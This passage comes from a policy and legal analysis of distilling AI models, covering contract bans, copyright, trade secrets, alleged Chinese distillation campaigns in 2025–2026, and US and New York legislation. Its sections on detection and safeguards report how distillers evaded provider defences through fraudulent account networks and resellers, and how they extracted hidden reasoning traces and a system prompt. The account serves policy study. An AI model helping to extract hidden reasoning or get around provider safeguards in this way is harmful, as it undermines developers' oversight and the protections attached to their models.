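OpenAI protected itself better in its May 2025 agreement. Customers who break its restrictions can owe lost profits, and the cap on the amount does not apply to wilful misconduct. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court for an order to stop the misuse. Arbitration is one reason to expect few published rulings, even if the companies enforce these clauses more often.

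A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer collects a million answers and gives them to another company, the developer can sue the customer, but it can sue the other company for interference with the contract only if that company knew of the terms and induced the breach. A company that finds the answers on a public website has done neither. Google tried to extend the reach of its terms by defining Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and by treating any use as acceptance. A court might accept this for somebody who downloads a file with the license attached, but is unlikely to accept it for somebody who trains on Gemma's output without knowing where it came from.

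### Copyright and preemption

Copyright would also cover people who never agreed to the contract, because it binds everyone. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) shows how this can help. Ross wanted to train a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Thomson Reuters refused to give Ross a license, so Ross bought memos from another company that had used Westlaw to write them. A federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). The judge rejected Ross's defense of fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying, because Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw. Ross appealed.

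Most of what a language model writes probably has no copyright in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not normally make the user the author of the result. Even if an output had copyright, the developer would usually have assigned it to the customer. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, which might let it keep any rights in outputs that a customer uses to train a model in breach of those terms. Britain has a separate rule that gives copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for them, so model outputs may have copyright there.

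Henderson and Lemley think that model parameters are largely uncopyrightable too, since a training program sets them without human creative choices. If they are right, a model license is only a contract, and someone who gets the parameters from a third party without ever agreeing to the license may not be bound by it.

The lack of copyright also makes the contract claim less certain. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about when a contract claim is preempted. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on CD and put the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that barred commercial use, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties while copyright affects everyone.

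The appeals court in New York took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it does not own, claimed that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that this was in substance a copyright claim and rejected it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco likewise refused to let X use its terms to stop a company from copying users' public posts, because that would have let X create a private copyright system.

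A ban on distillation resembles the license in *ProCD* in some respects, since the customer makes a promise about a particular use and the developer does not try to control all copying. A developer could also argue that text without an author falls outside copyright law, so copyright law would not displace a contract about it. But the argument in *Bright Data* has some force here, because the developer is trying to restrict machine-written text that Congress and the courts have left free for anyone to use. Henderson and Lemley expect the recent decisions to make such terms harder to enforce. A developer still has a reasonable case against a direct customer, particularly in a court that follows *ProCD*.

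### Trade secrets and computer access

American trade-secret law protects valuable information from people who obtain it by improper means, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Answers that a company sells to its customers are hardly secret. Anthropic's terms also classify outputs as the customer's confidential information, which would make it harder for Anthropic to claim them as its own trade secrets. Hidden reasoning traces and system prompts qualify more easily. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had tricked OpenEvidence's model into revealing its system prompt.

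Federal law also provides that reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The best precedent for a developer is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a website that gave the public free insurance quotes. The appeals court in Atlanta held that using a bot to collect millions of quotes could still be misappropriation, because no human could have gathered so many by hand. A distiller who collects millions of answers does something similar, but Compulife's secret was a database that the bot partly copied, while a student model only learns to behave like its teacher.

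The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, punishes access without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the access illegal under the Act. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who queries a model to distil it breaches the contract but does not violate the Act. The developer has a better claim if it has already closed the customer's account and the customer returns under another identity, or if the customer uses stolen passwords.

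### Objections from competition law

A clause that stops customers from competing is open to an objection that doesn't apply to a clause against fraud or malware. Henderson and Lemley consider competition clauses even less likely to survive a legal challenge than rules on responsible use.

An unusually strict California statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that an agreement between businesses is void only if it harms competition more than it helps. Federal antitrust law applies a similar test, and a challenger usually has to show that the company has power in its market. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company had made customers promise not to write competing software for 99 years, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce its copyright while the misuse continued.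 This doctrine of copyright misuse defeats a copyright claim but would not automatically void a contract.

Anthropic defends its clause by saying that customers who train competitors on Claude use its own infrastructure and investment against it, and that such restrictions are standard across the industry. The investment argument has some merit, because developers would have less reason to build an expensive model if a competitor could buy the benefit of it for the price of a few billion tokens. The fact that the restrictions are standard also weakens the case for them, because a customer who rejects one company's terms will find much the same terms at the next.

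How much the clauses restrict competition depends on which other models a start-up can train on. It can use DeepSeek or Gemma 4 outputs without restriction, so it isn't shut out of the market, but these models are weaker than the teacher models its largest competitors use internally. A court would probably accept a ban on copying a model wholesale more readily than a ban on building any product that might compete with a company that sells chatbots, coding tools and medical software.

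### The charge of inconsistency

Critics call developers hypocritical for forbidding training on their outputs after training their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI over such training in December 2023. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of collecting users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic denied the claims. Both companies' terms for individuals are also lopsided, since they let the company train on a user's conversations unless the user opts out, but forbid the user from training a competing model on them.

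Developers usually answer that the law treats the two cases differently. OpenAI maintains that training on publicly available text is fair use and so requires no permission, and it notes that publishers can opt out. It has a contract with its customers but had none with most authors whose work it used. Developers can also cite *Ross*, where copying to build a direct substitute was not fair use, and argue that a student model substitutes for its teacher more directly than a chatbot substitutes for a novel.

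In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in San Francisco accepted part of this answer, holding that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The judge compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and thought authors had no right to be protected from the competition that might follow. It is hard to see why Anthropic should have more protection than the authors when a student model is trained on Claude's outputs, unless the contract alone makes the difference. Reddit's suit challenges even that distinction, because Reddit says it had contract terms too.

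A distiller sued under these terms gains little in court by pointing out that the AI company trained on other people's writing. A judge can refuse to grant an order to a party that has behaved badly, but usually only if the misconduct concerns the same transaction, and the distiller was not harmed by the use of somebody else's novel. The inconsistency matters more politically, because it is difficult for a company to ask the government to protect its outputs while it opposes similar protection for the people who wrote its training data.

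### What a permit could borrow

Anthropic also gives safety reasons for its restrictions. A model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how people use it. A regulator would share these concerns, but the clauses depend on whether a model competes with Anthropic. They forbid training a harmless general chatbot on Claude's outputs, yet they might not cover a specialized model for designing toxins, because it might not compete with anything Anthropic sells. Other rules in Anthropic's usage policy could forbid the toxin model. A permit should therefore depend on what the trained model can do and who will have access to it, instead of whether it competes with the developer of the original model.

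Several of these terms would still be useful in a permit. OpenAI's exception for classifiers that customers keep private would exempt much ordinary business software. Google's old definition of a Gemma derivative covers a model trained to perform like Gemma, but not one that happened to pick up some Gemma text from the web. A regulator could use a similar test of purpose, though developers would then have to keep records of why they trained each model as they did. Meta's naming rule is a crude way to trace which models another model was trained from, and a permit could instead require a confidential record of the teacher models. Anthropic requires customers to help verify their identity and how they use the service, and a regulator could require permit holders to check both.

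The regulator could not rely on the developer to enforce the terms. Anthropic can approve an exception for any customer, and a developer may decline to sue because the customer is valuable or the evidence would be embarrassing. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives no rights to anyone outside the contract, so neither a regulator nor a person harmed by a student model could enforce the ban. A permit condition would make the holder answerable to the regulator for taking reasonable precautions, such as limiting bulk collection and promptly reporting suspected distillation, whether or not it sued.

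The contracts put few limits on training by the developer itself. Anthropic's business terms bar it from training models on customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 bars OpenAI from using them to improve its services unless the customer agrees. These clauses protect customers' data, but they leave either company free to distil its strongest model into a cheaper one using answers it generates for itself. A regulator who wanted to restrict that practice would therefore have no contract wording to copy.

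## Disputes over alleged distillation, 2025–2026

A ban on training on model outputs, whether in a contract or a permit, works only if someone can find out who has broken it. Since January 2025, American AI companies and the US government have accused eight Chinese developers of training on American models' answers without permission. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and defends the practice. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the accusers' records of their own customers, which the public has seen only in summary.

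### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The first dispute began days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it declined to give details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people it believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service the previous autumn. That April, a House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told the committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

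To the extent that DeepSeek has answered, it says OpenAI's outputs reached R1's base model only through web pages. The strongest version of OpenAI's accusation is less plausible because R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and OpenAI hid the reasoning traces that would have been most useful to copy. But R1 went through several further stages of training. Outsiders can't tell whether any of OpenAI's answers were used in those stages, because OpenAI has not published its logs and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

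### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Google and Anthropic made similar complaints in February 2026. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

Anthropic made a much larger and more detailed accusation on February 23. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of false accounts.

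Anthropic says it first looked for unusual traffic, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts that all exercise one narrow skill, and then linked the accounts to each other and to a company. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through their metadata (the technical details attached to each request). Metadata from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata, technical infrastructure and the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

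The switch to a new model is weak evidence on its own, because a reseller with thousands of ordinary customers would also move much of its traffic to a new model when its customers asked for it. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 false accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The metadata about individual employees is far stronger evidence if Anthropic interpreted it correctly, but Anthropic's report does not include the metadata.

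Anthropic responded by building software to detect distillation, tightening checks on the types of account that resellers abused most, and sharing what it knew with other companies and the authorities. The government responded on April 23 with a memorandum, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In it, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The government also promised in the memorandum to share information, help with defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any.

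### The June accusation against Alibaba

In late June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. According to Uren's summary of the letter, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic argued that the campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner. It asked the government to penalize such behaviour and noted that Alibaba has shares listed in New York.

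In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The administration did not go ahead, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Anthropic gave a much higher figure in September, when its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. According to the report, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

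The June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place between June 6 and the end of July. That is over 2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. If so, Alibaba's operators more than tripled their traffic while Anthropic was trying to stop them. Anthropic may instead have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June, in which case its first figure was too low.

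### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. American agencies later alleged that the company had trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

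Moonshot would have had little time to collect the data, because Fable 5 was offline from June 12 until July 1. A few weeks could still have been enough, since even a small set of examples can improve a model's reasoning. Anthropic's September report does not clearly support the allegation, because only one of the distillation cases it describes involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes an attempt by another company, Z.AI (known in China as Zhipu), to extract Fable's cyber abilities. If that is the one case, the agencies must have had other evidence about Moonshot.

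On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks, and American suppliers need a license to sell to a company on the Entity List. American law gives model outputs little protection as intellectual property, so it is far from clear to developers which distillation would count as theft and risk either penalty.

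Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. When Reuters asked about distillation on November 17, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

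### The advisory of September 8

The US government made its most specific accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

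For most of the companies, the agencies list the American models involved and the skills the company wanted. StepFun allegedly used nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI to improve its Step 4 model at coding and working as an agent. MiniMax allegedly sought reasoning and software engineering skills for its M2 model, and allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the allegation that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

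Some of the advisory's details are hard to believe as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Only two of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, clearly existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the stated end of the campaign. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so some of the later models could have contributed to the updates, but not to the original models.

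The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published under a permissive license. Including it blurs the difference between breaking a company's terms and using a model the company gave away.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation. They are right that it does not reflect the model's full cost, but DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

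The advisory gives no count of exchanges for DeepSeek or Moonshot and no explanation of how the agencies connected the traffic to either company. The agencies may well have intelligence that they can't publish. They may also have relied on what American companies told them, in which case the advisory adds little independent confirmation.

Anthropic published its own report two days later and accused seven laboratories, adding Xiaomi and SenseTime to companies the agencies had named. The table combines the figures from Anthropic's two reports, including some that Infobae took from the September report.

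| Company | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
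| Z.AI | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

### China's answer

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory on September 9. According to a translation published by National Law Review, the ministry said the accusation of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies use everywhere, including in the United States, and said the method spreads the benefits of AI to developing countries.

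The ministry then accused Washington of a double standard. It said that China shares its open models with the world and that American companies' own reports show they distil these models extensively, yet the United States calls the same practice an attack when Chinese companies do it. The ministry also objected to security agencies taking the side of private companies in a commercial matter. It said that some of those companies impose unfair terms on users, including broad geographical restrictions, and that the advisory appeared to endorse those terms. In its view, the real aim was to preserve an American monopoly on computing power and data.

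The ministry offered talks on equal terms, but said that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The state news agency Xinhua reported the same points in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). According to CNN, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China's progress in AI reflected its own strength in science and technology.

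The legal objection has some merit, because distillation is not illegal in itself and contract law gives developers only a limited remedy. But Anthropic also alleges that the resellers opened accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen login credentials. In its statement, the ministry does not address these allegations or deny that the six companies trained on the outputs of American models. It denies that distillation happened on an industrial scale and defends the practice in general, which is consistent with much of the conduct that the agencies described.

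### Inkling and the charge of a double standard

At least one American developer has said openly that it trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The company used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of post-training, which is compatible with its description of Inkling as "a model we trained from scratch" in *Inkling* (2026). It says its next model will rely entirely on its own post-training data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*.

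The coding company Cursor also built a model on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. This is further evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models, though starting from another model's parameters is not distillation.

Inkling is therefore evidence for the ministry's claim that distillation is common practice on both sides. It does not show that American companies do what the agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing, because Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to use and Thinking Machines disclosed using it. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 draws the same distinction in *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026), which treats borrowing from DeepSeek and Kimi as legitimate because both publish their parameters and let developers use them. The article considers it more embarrassing than the borrowing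 that Inkling still scored below its Chinese teachers on several benchmarks.

China has a better argument about access. A Chinese company can't lawfully buy Claude even for uses that have nothing to do with training, while an American company can download Kimi K2.5. Opening sales to China would remove that inequality, but Chinese customers would still face the contract terms against training competing models, which also apply to American customers.

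### How far the account data can be trusted

Anthropic's figures show why investigators need to look at many accounts together. The last column gives the number of exchanges per account per day.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Z.AI, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
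| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that makes 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock, which would be odd for a person but ordinary for a coding agent. Six requests a day would be unremarkable for anyone. A per-customer usage limit would have missed the Moonshot traffic, so Anthropic had to rely on what the accounts had in common.

Linking accounts to one another does not show who is behind them. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers serve students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and Uren notes that some of them sell records of their customers' exchanges to Chinese developers. A company that buys such records can train on Claude's answers without making any requests itself, and would not appear in Anthropic's account data.

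The exchange counts in the table are also a better measure of how much the companies used Claude than of how much they learned from it, because an exchange did not necessarily become a training example. The Moonshot traffic consisted of requests from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed these to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly diverted its users' requests in a similar way. Alibaba used Claude for research and to build its training software as well as for distillation. The companies may also have needed only a small part of what they collected, since Anthropic reports that in its own research fewer exchanges were enough for a significant gain in ability.

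The claims about relayed customer requests may be the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic says that many of the requests came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe and contained names, email addresses and company data. A privacy regulator could ask those services for their records.

The best evidence that does not depend on the accusers comes from Chinese documents. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on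 GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents. These papers make it hard to argue that Chinese developers never train on the outputs of American models. However, they involve small models trained with older teachers, so they don't prove anything about flagship models such as Kimi K3.

The documents only partially support the agencies' claim about the Chinese government. Eight Chinese agencies issued a policy in January 2026 that encourages distillation for use in manufacturing, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers have also asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection. Those questions suggest that officials know of the practice but don't show that they direct it.

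Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look important, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that export controls therefore work better than they appear to. Several Chinese developers probably did train on American models' outputs without permission, at least some of them on a large scale. But an exact count of exchanges would not show whether this was the main cause of their progress or one factor among several.

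### Whether safeguards slow distillers

If distillation matters as much as the agencies say, blocking it should delay new Chinese models. The first evidence came in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, that month but had fallen behind. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new American rule on remote computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

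This is one anonymous account of one model. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a model that size could be late for many reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. Still, the account comes from someone who knows the company's operations rather than from an American competitor, and it implies that Z.AI was counting on outputs that the safeguards now withhold.

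According to the same report, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. This delay would come from a shortage of chips, so the forecast is not further evidence about safeguards.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards mainly disrupt post-training, so they should slow the updates that companies release between flagship models. Limits on computing, he said, affect the long initial training runs that flagships need. Z.AI's experience does not fully match this account, since its flagship was late while its update came out. However, a flagship also needs post-training, and the update built on a model that Z.AI already had.

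Anthropic reports mixed results from its defences. One laboratory tested over twelve thousand requests designed to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then scaled up the few methods that worked. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. According to Infobae, Z.AI switched from Fable to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. OpenAI says it also stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

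Uren doubts that any measure short of a complete ban will work for long, because enough people in China will pay for American models that resellers can afford to adapt. In July, he reported that Chinese users paid 70 to 90% less than the official prices. A lasting rise in resellers' prices would be a better sign that safeguards were working than the number of accounts a company has closed.

Stronger safeguards also affect honest customers. The agencies advise companies to watch for use that never pauses and for new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. A small company that sets its agents to work overnight would show both signs. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also suggest that providers move suspected distillers to a weaker model, or limit how deeply the model reasons, without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would pay for the better model, get worse answers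 and not know to complain.

A distiller that one provider shuts out can also go to another. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, says that Moonshot began to use models from Google and Meta as answers from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to get. For this reason, the agencies recommend that providers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see. But where a developer has published a model's parameters, as Meta has with Llama, a distiller can run the model on its own chips, which leaves no traffic for these companies to compare.

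## Turning the contract ban into a statute or a permit condition

Governments can give the ban in developers' contracts the force of law in three ways. They can punish anyone who extracts a model's outputs without authorization, and Congress is considering a bill to do this. They can regulate a distilled model in its own right, even if its own training took little computation. New York enacted a clause that did this, then removed it. Or they can keep an ordinary limit on training compute and add the teacher model's computation to the student's total. The European Commission counts part of the teacher's computation.

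### Punishing unauthorized extraction

The American bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records a vote of 43 to 0 for an amended text. In July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged Congress to fix the bill before taking it further in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026).

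As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The model must belong to an American owner who keeps its parameters private. The person querying it must also do at least one of the following:

- get around an access control, an identity check or a geographic restriction
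- use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs

A breach of the terms is therefore enough, even by a customer who registered honestly and paid in full. Officials may infer the customer's purpose from the queries' volume and timing, their focus on particular skills, coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in its accusations.

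The penalties apply only to foreigners. The bill's term "entity of concern" covers companies based in China or Russia and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A start-up in Toronto that trained a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers could face sanctions, while a start-up in Boston that did the same would face only a claim for breach of contract.

The State Department would have 180 days from enactment to assess who had carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts, and would then publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, but only companies identified after the first assessment. The President could choose to freeze the assets of any identified company, including those identified in the first assessment.

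Supporters see the bill as an addition to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says it closes a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. The Center for Data Innovation agrees that existing law is probably too weak against state-affiliated campaigns, but objects that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. This is a good objection, because developers write those terms for commercial reasons and can change them whenever they like, so a company's lawyers would decide what counts as a threat to national security. Congress could drop the clause on terms of use and keep the ones on fraud and access controls. The bill would still cover the conduct Anthropic describes, since the resellers allegedly used false identities and stolen cards.

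The bill also excludes any training that the model's owner authorizes, however dangerous the student model might be, and it gives no one the power to test, restrict or withdraw a student that already exists. These omissions make sense in a law against theft, but a regulator who wants to limit the spread of a dangerous capability would need power over both authorized training and existing students.

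The White House memorandum of April 2026 came a day after the committee's vote. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it is numbered NSTM-4 and went to the heads of executive departments and agencies. The memorandum's author, Michael Kratsios, also objected to distillation on safety grounds, writing that it lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). The memorandum instructs agencies but cannot create an offence. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that further policy should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

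The memorandum also promised more information sharing, but developers may hesitate to tell competitors what they know about customers. A separate bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let AI developers and security researchers share more information with one another, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

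### Regulating the distilled model

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, took a different approach. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The developer of a distilled model could thus owe the same duties as the developer of the original model, including writing a safety protocol and reporting safety incidents.

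The clause would not have covered most publicly known distilled models. The Act counted only the cost of the final training run, at average cloud prices. Training a student with 10²³ FLOP would take about 35,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak eight-bit speed. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $90,000, while $5 million buys about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's students, whose training on R1's answers took around 10²¹ FLOP, would have cost far too little to be covered.

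The definition of distillation was narrow too. It covered only supervised learning, in which the student learns from example answers, so it would probably not have applied to a developer who used the teacher only to grade the student's attempts. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The teacher had to meet the $100 million test itself, so a student of a student was not covered.

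The duties also applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled models, at $5 million each, would have had to make more than twenty to qualify. The clause therefore applied mainly to the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own larger ones. Covering these was sensible, but the clause left out the low-cost imitators that most supporters of a ban worry about.

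Another provision of the 2025 Act touched on inference compute, tool access and training on model outputs. It required a developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether a model could "be executed with increased computational resources", combined with other software or used to create another frontier model in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. The Act put no specific limit on any of these uses.

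Neither provision survived in the amended Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. She had signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the "knowledge distillation prong" and the cost threshold. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model only by training compute above 10²⁶ operations. Its list of what a safety framework must cover does not mention extra computation, added software or the creation of other models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

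Most of the changes brought New York into line with California, so the removal does not show that lawmakers had found the clause unworkable. The new definition counts the computation behind an earlier model toward a new model's total if the developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies the earlier model, but not if the developer only trains on its answers.

### One student under three counting rules

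Suppose a regulator prohibits training above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a teacher model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the prohibition stays in service. The teacher generates 10 billion tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each, for a total of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer then uses 10²³ FLOP to train a student model on those tokens and some other text.

| What counts | Student's total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 10²³ FLOP | Passes, at 1% of the cap |
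| Its training and the writing of the data | 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP | Passes |
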